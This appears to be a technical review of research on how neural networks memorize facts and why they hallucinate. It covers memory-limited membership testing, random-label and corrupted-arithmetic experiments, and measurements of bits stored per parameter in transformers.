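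This supports the theory only in part. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while repetition at the start reduced their hallucinations by 8 to 10 percent. The theory doesn't predict this difference, because it implies only that a badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating, not that it will. The models also chose what to write about, so a model could improve its hallucination score by writing more often about the people whose biographies it saw repeatedly, without becoming more accurate about anyone else.

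### When the model has seen every fact

The singleton bound concerns facts the model has never seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, instead assume that the model has seen every true fact and may reject everything else. A model with enough memory would then make no errors. They ask what happens when memory is limited.

One theory treats recognizing arbitrary facts as membership testing, a standard task in computer science. The true facts are the keys, scattered at random among a far larger number of plausible statements. A program can store some information about the keys and must later determine whether a given statement is one of them. A Bloom filter, invented in 1970, does this with much less memory than a full list. It never rejects a key, but it sometimes accepts a statement that isn't one.

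The simplest case is a program that accepts every true fact and a share ε of the false statements. Suppose there are u plausible statements. An observer who hasn't seen the program's memory knows only that each fact is one of the u. Reading the memory narrows this to the roughly εu statements that the program accepts. Narrowing the possibilities by a factor of 1/ε takes log2(1/ε) bits, so the program must store at least that many per fact. It needs about 6.6 bits per fact to accept only 1 percent of false statements, and about 10.0 to accept only 0.1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in false acceptances requires another 3.3 bits per fact.

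Guo and Li extend this to programs that give each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Let K(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and N(x) the share of false statements that receive it. The minimum memory in bits per fact is

KL(K‖N) = Σ K(x) log2(K(x)/N(x))

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The program needs memory only to give facts a different mix of scores from false statements. In the simple case, every fact and a share ε of the false statements get a score of 1, so the formula again gives log2(1/ε). The formula is exact in the limit where true facts are numerous but make up a vanishing share of all plausible statements. Information theorists call this kind of result a rate-distortion theorem because it gives the least memory needed for a given level of error.

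The program can also reduce false acceptances by forgetting some facts, which it then rejects. With 5.5 bits of memory per fact, it could accept every fact and 2.2 percent of false statements, reject a tenth of the facts and accept 1 percent of false statements, or reject half the facts and accept only about 0.01 percent. But the false acceptance rate can't reach zero unless the program rejects every fact or has unlimited memory. A stricter threshold for accepting statements makes the program accept fewer false statements and reject more facts, but it can't improve on this trade-off.

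A question about a person's birthday has 365 possible answers. Even if a program accepts each false one independently with a probability of only 1 percent, there is a 97 percent chance that it will accept at least one date for somebody who isn't in its data. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 15 bits per fact, which is the 8.5 bits needed to store a birthday plus 6.6 to recognize, with a 1 percent error rate, whether the name is in its data.

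### Why the errors are confident

Guo and Li study the usual training loss, which is −ln x when a fact gets the score x and −ln(1 − x) when a false statement does. They show that, for a given amount of memory, the best strategy is to give all the facts one score, give the same score to a share q of the false statements, and give zero to the rest. This takes log2(1/q) bits of memory per fact. Even with so little memory, a model does better this way than by giving uncertain scores to everything.

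A Bloom filter, which accepts every stored fact but also some false statements, illustrates this. Anything it rejects is certainly false and should score zero. A false statement it accepts matches the stored information exactly as a fact would, so both should get the same score. With 5 bits per fact, the filter would accept 1 in 32 false statements. If facts and false statements count equally in training, the best score for everything accepted is 32/33, or about 97 percent. Any threshold that removes the accepted false statements then removes all the facts too.

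The 97 percent figure depends on giving facts and false statements equal weight in training. If false statements counted a thousand times as much as facts, the best score for the accepted statements would be about 3 percent. The model still couldn't distinguish the facts from some of the false statements, but it would have low confidence in all of them. The theorem therefore explains why the model can't tell some errors from facts, but its confidence in those errors depends on the relative weight of facts and false statements in training.

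### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers, with between about 8,800 and 33,000 parameters, on random strings of letters. They used 15,145 strings of 15 letters as the facts and other random strings as the false statements. As predicted, the models scored some false strings as high as the facts. Based on the distributions of scores, the models stored about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the researchers gave the facts more weight in training, the models recalled them better but accepted many more false strings.

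They also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a released two-billion-parameter model, by training only a small number of added parameters. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Each false ISBN combined the first four digits of a real one with random digits and a correct check digit. Across twelve runs, the model stored 14 to 22 percent more information than the minimum. In one typical ISBN run, it stored about 3.4 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an ideal program that accepted every real ISBN would accept about 9 percent of the false ones.

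The trade-off was much the same for ISBNs as for random numbers. Guo and Li conclude that knowledge from pretraining sped up the training without changing the final trade-off. The similarity is partly a result of the design, because the false ISBNs had valid check digits and the same prefixes as the real ones, so knowing those patterns was little help in telling them apart. The experiments also trained models to score statements as true or false, using many labeled false examples. Ordinary pretraining text has no such labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a chatbot will write.

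Even in a model with billions of parameters, arbitrary facts compete with rules for capacity. A grammatical pattern helps predict words on every page, while a birthday may help on only one, so the model tends to learn the pattern first. Guo and Li argue that arbitrary facts get only the capacity left over. They also note that weight decay and similar methods discourage the model from storing details. Researchers therefore have to measure how much capacity is available for arbitrary facts, because the number of parameters alone doesn't determine it.

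### Missing data or missing memory

A calibrated model with unlimited memory but incomplete data would still invent birthdays for people it had never read about. It could avoid these errors by abstaining, because with perfect memory it could identify whose birthdays it had seen. If the model had complete data but limited memory, the singleton bound would no longer require any errors, but Guo and Li's theorem would still predict them, even though the model could reject any statement.

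The first argument allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. Abstaining from every question takes no memory, but by the second argument, abstaining only when the model hasn't stored the answer takes memory for each fact, because the model has to distinguish the facts it has stored from everything else. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to training and scoring that reward guesses, rather than to an inherent defect in language models. Better scoring could lead a model to abstain when it can detect that it lacks the answer, but by Guo and Li's argument, it can't make a model whose memory is full better at distinguishing stored facts from others.

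In theory, a model doesn't need much more memory to make false acceptances far rarer. Going from 10 to 20 bits per fact would reduce them from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. More parameters could sharply reduce the errors that come from limited memory if training used them for facts, but they can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

A model could invent references because the facts were rare or missing in its training data, or because it lacked the capacity to store them. Obscure papers may appear only once in the data or not at all, while widely cited ones may be lost because the model used its limited capacity for other facts. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what was in the training data and how much of it the model can store.

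## Experiments with random labels and corrupted data

Researchers can know exactly what a network has to store by making its training data arbitrary. They replace each label in a collection of photographs with a random one and train a network on the result. A photograph of a frog may now be labeled "truck", and it keeps that label throughout training. As with the coin-toss labels in Gardner's problem, the network can lower its training error only by memorizing. The researchers then train an identical network on the true labels and compare the two.

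Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, assigned random labels to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. An image network with about 1.6 million parameters learned every random label. It scored 9.8 percent on new photographs, about what guessing would give with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted all its training data but scored 85.8 percent on new photographs. A larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only modestly longer than training on true labels and required no changes to the settings.

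A random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits to store, so the random CIFAR-10 labels contained about 166,000 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per network parameter. A perceptron can store two bits per weight, so this network was probably far below its capacity.

The network's design and training method were the same in both cases, so they can't by themselves explain why one network generalized and the other did not. Regularization doesn't explain it either. The network generalized well without weight decay or random cropping of the pictures, reaching 85.8 percent accuracy on new photographs, compared with 89.1 percent when both were used. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the network learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the rest. It still fitted all the training labels, but its error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

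### Real data are not learned like noise

A network that can memorize everything might do so even when the labels are real. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network 100 times, each time from different starting weights and for one pass through the data. With real data, the network got some pictures right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With inputs of pure noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. Real pictures are easy or hard depending on how well they fit a pattern, which would make no difference if the network stored each picture separately.

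They also randomized between 20 and 80 percent of the labels. Accuracy on new pictures peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as the network memorized the random ones. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made random labels harder to fit but had little effect on accuracy with real data.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the weight matrices of inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. The rank of a matrix is roughly the number of independent patterns in it. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 10 can be written with 20,000 numbers instead of a million, so the network's weights are more compressible when its data are. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a method that pushes weights toward low rank. On MNIST, a collection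 of handwritten digits, with 60 percent of the labels corrupted, accuracy on new digits was 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, and the network memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

### What memorizing a single photograph is worth

Feldman's theorem implies that memorizing rare examples helps a network generalize. To test this on real photographs, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much networks memorize each training image. Training with and without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, giving each network a random 70 percent of the training images. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200. An image's memorization score is the share of networks trained with it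 that classified it correctly, minus the share of networks trained without it that did.

They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet, where about 32 percent of the training images scored at least 0.3. Many high-scoring images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Removing that 32 percent from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps because some of the memorized images are mislabeled and don't improve accuracy.

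Matched pairs provide stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which training on one image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing one of these photographs helped with one or two similar photographs and hardly anything else. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or shots from the same series, which exaggerates the benefit of memorization, but over 80 percent of the pairs were weaker and usually showed different, though similar-looking, objects.

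### Why a lookup table is a poor description

A lookup table stores each picture and its label as a separate entry. For a new picture, it could return the label of the most similar stored picture. If networks worked this way and all used the same measure of similarity, networks trained with the same random labels would make the same predictions.

Networks that learn the same random labels can still disagree about new photographs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new photographs, each network grew more confident during training while the networks disagreed more and more. Across different starting weights, the predictions for a new photograph were spread evenly over the ten classes.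 Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, summed up a similar comparison as one way to learn and N ways to memorize.

This rules out a lookup table with a shared measure of similarity, but each network could still have a measure of its own that depends on its starting weights. Attri and Guth's other experiment tests whether the entries are separate. If they were, the number of exposures needed to learn one label would not depend on how many other labels the network was learning. They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 photographs and recorded how many passes it took to fit 95 percent of the labels. Each pass gives every photograph one exposure. The results roughly followed

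exposures needed = a + b/n

where n is the number of photographs. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, so each photograph needed about 59 exposures in the smallest dataset and only 36 in the largest. The number also fell when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels, so the effect does not depend on edges, textures or anything else that natural pictures share.

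The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. The network updated its parameters after every 108 pictures, so b/n passes is about 700 updates for a dataset of any size. This looks like a fixed number of start-up updates, which a network with more data completes in fewer passes. If so, the labels may share only an early phase of training that makes later memorizing possible, and extra data would not keep reducing the training needed per label.

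Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism, and they ran each setting only once. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the benefit remained for random labels but disappeared for random pixels at the larger sizes. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend: larger sets of noise took more passes to memorize. Differences in spare capacity might explain the conflicting results, since a network near its capacity should memorize more slowly as data are added.

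### Reading random labels from a normally trained network

Training on random labels shows what a network can memorize, but not how much it normally memorizes. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving every ImageNet training picture a second label, chosen at random from 100,000, and adding an output layer, or head, to predict it. They trained only this head on the random labels, while the rest of the network, a vision transformer, learned from the true labels as usual.

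By the end of training, the head predicted about 70 percent of the random labels correctly, compared with one in 100,000 by chance. A head trained on the features of an untrained network could not learn the labels. Learning the true classes had therefore made individual pictures easy to tell apart. Accuracy was almost zero for a head attached after the first layer and high for heads attached to later layers.

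The head's own weights store the random labels, so its accuracy measures how identifiable a picture is in the network's features. Feldman and Zhang's score, by contrast, is high only when the rest of the data don't predict the picture's true label. A typical photograph of a frog can be identifiable but have a low score, because a network would classify it correctly without training on it. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the two measures was 0.08, although repeated measurements with the head agreed closely with each other.

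Becker and colleagues then trained the rest of the network to make the head fail, which suppressed memorization directly. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy, partly because some of the test pictures duplicate training pictures. The ImageNet gain also disappeared when the researchers used only a small part of the data. When they made some ImageNet classes rare, a network that could not memorize failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. These results fit Feldman's account, in which memorizing matters most where examples are scarce.

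Suppressing memorization in one layer can also move it to others. When the penalty applied only to the final layer, random labels became easier to read from several earlier layers.

### Arithmetic tables with wrong answers

Unlike photographs, arithmetic has an exact rule to compare a network with. Addition modulo 97 means adding two numbers from 0 to 96 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, much as a clock does with 12. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, after replacing 35 percent of the training answers with random ones.

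Without regularization, the network reproduced nearly all of the roughly 1,650 corrupted answers and got nearly all the new sums right. It had learned both the rule and its exceptions, as Farné and colleagues require of a learner in their model. It had about 146,000 weights, so capacity was not scarce.

The rule is easy to recognize inside the network. In a unit that has learned it, the weights for the numbers 0 to 96 rise and fall in a regular wave. Together, such units give each possible answer q to the sum m + n a score proportional to

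Σ cos(2πf(m + n − q)/97)

where the sum runs over the units and f is the frequency of each unit's wave. For the right answer, m + n − q is a multiple of 97, so every cosine equals 1 and the terms add up. For any other answer, the waves largely cancel.

Doshi and colleagues scored each unit by how closely its weights followed a single wave, and found that the units fell into two distinct groups. Pruning the least wavelike units removed the corrupted answers and left the rule intact, while pruning the most wavelike units did the reverse.

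Weight decay could remove the corrupted answers during training, as these results from Doshi and colleagues show:

| Weight decay | New sums right | Corrupted answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 5 | Nearly all | Some |
| 15 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 20 | Chance level | Chance level |

With weight decay set to 15, the network gave the correct sums for the corrupted entries, although those sums were not in its training data. At 20, it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero. Dropout also turned memorizing units into wavelike ones. Batch normalization, which rescales the output of each unit, left the memorizing units in place but reduced their influence. In a transformer and a deeper network, only weight decay made the network ignore all the corrupted answers.

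### When pruning is not enough

Networks do not always divide cleanly into two groups of units. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained similar networks with a different activation function on addition modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong. At 80 percent, the networks did badly on new sums, but their accuracy became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorized answers were overriding it.

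The network could find the rule even though four-fifths of its data contradicted it, because the wrong answers were spread evenly over 112 possibilities. Each wrong answer made up only about 0.7 percent of the data, while the correct answer made up 20 percent. Systematic errors, such as always adding one, would be far harder to overcome.

Pruning whole units helped much less than filtering the waves, because many units contributed to both the rule and the memorized answers. Filtering works only if researchers already know what form the rule takes inside the network, which they generally don't for grammar or common sense. Liu and Lu also found that even after networks were large enough to fit all the wrong answers, making them larger improved their accuracy on new sums. The extra parameters let the networks store the errors with less damage to the rule.

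A transformer can use a rule it has learned to memorize exceptions to that rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit addition problems, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted problems. Later it switched to the wrong digits it had been shown. Even then, an intermediate layer favored the correct digit about half the time, and the final layer replaced it with the wrong one.

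The change inside the model was small. On one corrupted problem, 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the activity of an influential unit that had previously responded to a broad range of sums fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the units' earlier activity, the model mostly stopped giving the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues also trained a model on invented people and questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model must identify the mentor to answer correctly, but it could memorize a wrong answer without doing so. Even so, erasing the mentor's identity from its internal activity also made it worse at reproducing the wrong answers. This is further evidence against a plain lookup table, which would need only the question.

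Results differ on whether networks learn the rule or the noise first. Du and colleagues, like Arpit and colleagues, found that networks learned the pattern first. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong answers slightly sooner than right ones at the start of training, and saw the same with handwritten digits. They used the whole dataset for every update, which they suggest gives each wrong label a stronger effect on the parameters. In other arithmetic experiments, networks start to generalize only long after they have memorized their training data. Networks therefore often learn patterns first, but this depends on the task and the training method.

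### How far this applies to real facts

If weight decay removes a memorized wrong sum, the network can still use the rule for addition to get the right answer. No rule gives a person's birthday, so a network that loses one can only guess. Irregular verbs break a rule, as corrupted sums do, but the irregular forms are correct, and a network that forgot them would replace "went" with "goed". Experiments that count forgetting corrupted examples as a success are therefore no evidence that less memorization would make a language model more accurate about facts.

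Each random label also belongs to a separate picture, whereas facts share people, places and wording. A model may learn a woman's birthday from one sentence and her employer from another, and both help it represent the same person. But it can also confuse her with other people who have the same name. Du and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this because the same invented person appears in many questions, but it used only 20 people at each step of the chain.

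These experiments usually test recall on the exact training inputs, as the Rules-and-Facts model does. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that the early random-label studies left out data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of each picture. Memorizing a label across crops and color changes is more like remembering a fact however somebody phrases the question.

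*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels don't only memorize but also learn properties of the images themselves. This can help or hurt when they later train on a new task. Random labels make the answers arbitrary but leave the structure of the inputs in place. Similarly, a language model trained on a page of birthdays still learns about names and dates.

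The experiments show that ordinary training can store large numbers of arbitrary associations, and that a network with enough capacity can often keep them alongside a rule. They are much weaker evidence about rare facts, because Attri and Guth's networks needed dozens of exposures to each random label, while an obscure person's birthday may appear only once in a language model's training data.

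## Experiments that measure how many facts a network can hold

Random-label experiments show that a network can store a certain number of arbitrary associations, but not how many more it could store. To measure capacity, researchers keep adding arbitrary data until the network can't store any more, then count the bits it has stored. Since 2024, several groups have done this with transformers, using invented people, company records and random strings.

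### How to count the bits in a biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a random name and six random attributes, drawn from 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The attributes have about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, so specifying one combination takes 47.6 bits. The biographies also give the city where the person works, which adds no bits because the employer determines it.

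Names also count as stored information. There are 160 million possible names, and a model that has learned which million of them are in the data has stored about log2 160, or 7.3 bits, per person.

A model may also know a fact partially. If it has narrowed a birth city from 200 equally likely options to two, it has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore calculate the stored bits from the model's loss:

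stored bits = N log2(N₀/e^p₁) + N log2(S₀/e^p₂)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible sets of details, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on the names and the details. The details add 0 bits per person if the model guesses them all (e^p₂ = S₀) and the full 47.6 bits if it has learned them all (p₂ = 0). The loss on the surrounding words doesn't count. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small correction terms, no training method can reach these losses with fewer bits of parameters than the formula gives.

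### Two bits per parameter after a thousand exposures

The experiments used versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The wording and order of the sentences describing a person changed each time that person appeared. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the fullest models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. It made no difference whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it.

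At two bits per parameter, the roughly 55 bits of information about each person in a dataset of a million take up about 27 parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This comparison is rough because it depends on a guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain.

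After only 100 exposures to each fact, the capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass over the text can provide a thousand exposures if the text states the fact that many times in different words, as it may for a capital city but won't for a stranger's birthday.

Two bits per parameter is also Gardner's limit for a perceptron. This may be a coincidence, because her limit applies to the best possible weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured what one training method achieved.

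A model can store a fact without being able to recall it. To test recall, the researchers trained the models further on questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer most questions about facts they had stored, and accuracy dropped noticeably only in models filled to capacity. This recall depended on training with varied wordings of each person's biography. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored almost as many bits, but the researchers' earlier work had found that models trained this way could answer almost none of the questions.

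### Rounded parameters and sparse experts

Quantization rounds a trained model's parameters to fewer bits each. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, so the models were using about a quarter of the 8-bit storage for facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may need rounding during training as well.

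A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token. Counting all its parameters, its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times lower after 100. A developer can therefore add room for facts without a matching increase in computation per token.

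Other design choices affected how quickly models stored facts more than how many they could eventually hold. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. With 1,000 exposures, a model without feed-forward blocks still reached about two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward blocks cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. GPT-2 also stored about 1.3 times as much at 100 exposures as the designs of two newer model families, LLaMA and Mistral. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later part of the same series, uses the 100-exposure test to compare designs.

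### Facts mixed with other text

Real training data contain much more than the facts a developer wants a model to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by taking only an eighth of the training text from useful biographies. The rest was junk, sampled from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw. When the model saw each person in the useful biographies 100 times, the junk reduced its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 exposures and no junk.

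Capacity didn't fall at all when the other seven-eighths of the training text repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, so the amount of other text did not by itself cause the loss. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding a website's name, such as wikipedia.org, to each page of training data could have the same effect.

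Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with real web text and found that storage was no longer proportional to model size. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30 percent of its training text, but about 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. More training did not make up for a low share. With 320,000 biographies making up 20 percent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

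Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, on top of a part that no model can remove. One more bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Spending it on a fact that makes up a share f of the training text lowers the loss by about f. A model that minimizes the total loss will therefore store the fact only if

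f > αA/M^(α+1)

when facts are a small part of the text. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so they can afford to store rarer facts. From the loss on web text, Gu and colleagues predicted that the threshold would fall as M^1.28, and they measured M^1.15. At the measured rate, doubling the model's size lets it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

The change was abrupt because all the biographies were equally common and crossed the threshold together. If a few had been common and many rare, a growing model would have added facts gradually, starting with the more common ones. The threshold also explains why removing biographies can improve recall. Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the total share of biographies in the text the same, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. The 410-million-parameter model went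 from recalling almost nothing to recalling about 37 percent of the facts.

Learning a rule can also depend on a threshold. Models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points only when worked examples made up a large enough share of their training text.

### Company records and redundant facts

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts, which are less tidy than invented biographies. The facts came from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with details such as their founding dates, legal representatives and longitudes. The researchers defined a model's fact capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce at least 95 percent exactly. Capacity grew linearly with model size for models with 30 million to 500 million parameters.

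The models' capacity also grew with the number of passes over the data, but leveled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize any facts to the 95 percent standard. When the researchers gave one model 10 percent more facts than its estimated limit, it could not learn them all even in 3,000 passes.

They found the same linear relationship on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, to memorize all of it in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact, so if a typical fact takes 20 bits, the model would store only 0.3 bits per parameter. They extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller, and more passes would reduce the number of parameters needed.

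Some of the company facts followed a pattern. A company's name might include its region, which gives a rough longitude, and a fruit shop usually has less capital than an investment firm. The models could sometimes predict such details for companies they had never seen. They also memorized these kinds of facts more easily, as one would expect if the pattern supplied some of the bits.

But the models often failed to save space when one fact implied another. Learning both who represents a company and which company that person represents was no easier than learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of companies' longitudes and the differences between them, even though subtracting the longitudes gives the differences. The models did save space when the related facts had the same form, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

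The format of a fact can matter in a similar way. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people from biographies and question-and-answer pairs. It answered nearly all the questions correctly but did worse on the biographies than a model that used separate tokens for the two formats, which suggests that the formats competed. Biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li would contain under a million bits for 15,000 people, so a lack of raw capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

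Lu and colleagues also found that models memorized fewer facts when they had to learn more general abilities at the same time, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a review is positive. The order of training mattered even more. A model that had learned companies' longitudes recalled none of them after training on who wrote which books. In practice, training data is mixed far more evenly, but a model may still lose a fact that appears only early in training.

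### Random strings and the limit of memorization

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorized a passage or could have predicted it anyway. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring compression. A text to which a model gives probability P can be encoded in about log2(1/P) bits. The model has memorized something about the text if using it makes the encoding shorter than is possible with only a reference model, which represents the general pattern. A reference model that can do the arithmetic already predicts the 31 digits of 2^100, so a model that gets them right has not necessarily memorized anything.

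Random strings have no general pattern, so every bit saved must come from memorization. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. As they added strings, each model memorized more until it reached a limit. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

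Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models used very little of the added precision to store data.

Several differences could explain why this is higher than the figure for biographies. Every token in a random string counts toward the total, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences that did not count. Their models also had to connect each detail to a name however the sentence was worded. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so a model trained on a set of 40,000 strings saw each one about 51,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats two to four bits per parameter as a plausible range and uses it to estimate the sizes of released models from the facts they can recall.

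With real text, the models' performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to learn patterns that passages share. They call this change grokking, though the term usually refers to generalization that arrives late in training.

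When trained on enough data, the models were no better at completing passages from their training data than passages they had never seen. The passages they completed correctly must therefore have been predictable. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so this result may not apply to text that appears on thousands of web pages.

### How large a model must be to rarely get trained facts wrong

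Developers can't infer from a capacity limit how often a model of practical size will be wrong. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) measured error rates using Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts such as the tracks on an album. Each fact appeared once per pass through the training data, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match any answer to that question in the data. When a model got a trained fact wrong, the correct answer had therefore been in its training data.

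Reducing the hallucination rate to 5 percent required a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered best for that amount of training data, and so about ten times as much compute. It also required at least 20 passes over the data, where developers typically make one or a few. Training for that long made the models worse at guessing facts they hadn't seen, which they got wrong at least half the time anyway.

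With model size and the number of training passes held fixed, more data made the results worse. More data usually improves language models, but here it mostly added facts to store.

The smallest dataset contained about 6.5 million facts. At two bits per parameter, a model with 25 million parameters would have less than 8 bits per fact, which is too few for many facts. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, would have nearly 500 bits per fact, so its remaining errors were not due to a lack of space. Many occurred because the model chose answers at random according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most likely answer, its error rate fell from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent, but it gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper with many authors.

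Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to identify the hallucinations. They report that the better a model was, the harder its remaining errors were to detect. Part of this effect comes from their scoring, which depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Its precision is 94 percent if half of a model's answers are wrong, but 46 percent if only 5 percent are wrong.

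### Does capacity grow exponentially?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This seems to contradict all the linear results above.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, whose length is the model's width. The embedding table has one row for each token. In these experiments, each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, and France. Every subject and object had its own token. The researchers used three relations and chose the objects at random. For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and carefully tuning the training settings.

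The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

width ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. This formula fit the data well, while a straight line and a power law did not. The number of parameters outside the embedding table is about 12 times the square of the width, so it grew very slowly too.

The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Choosing one of 16,640 objects takes about 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits in total. The smallest transformer that learned them had a width of 19 and 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. At 32 bits each, those parameters can store less than 150,000 bits, so they could not hold all the facts.

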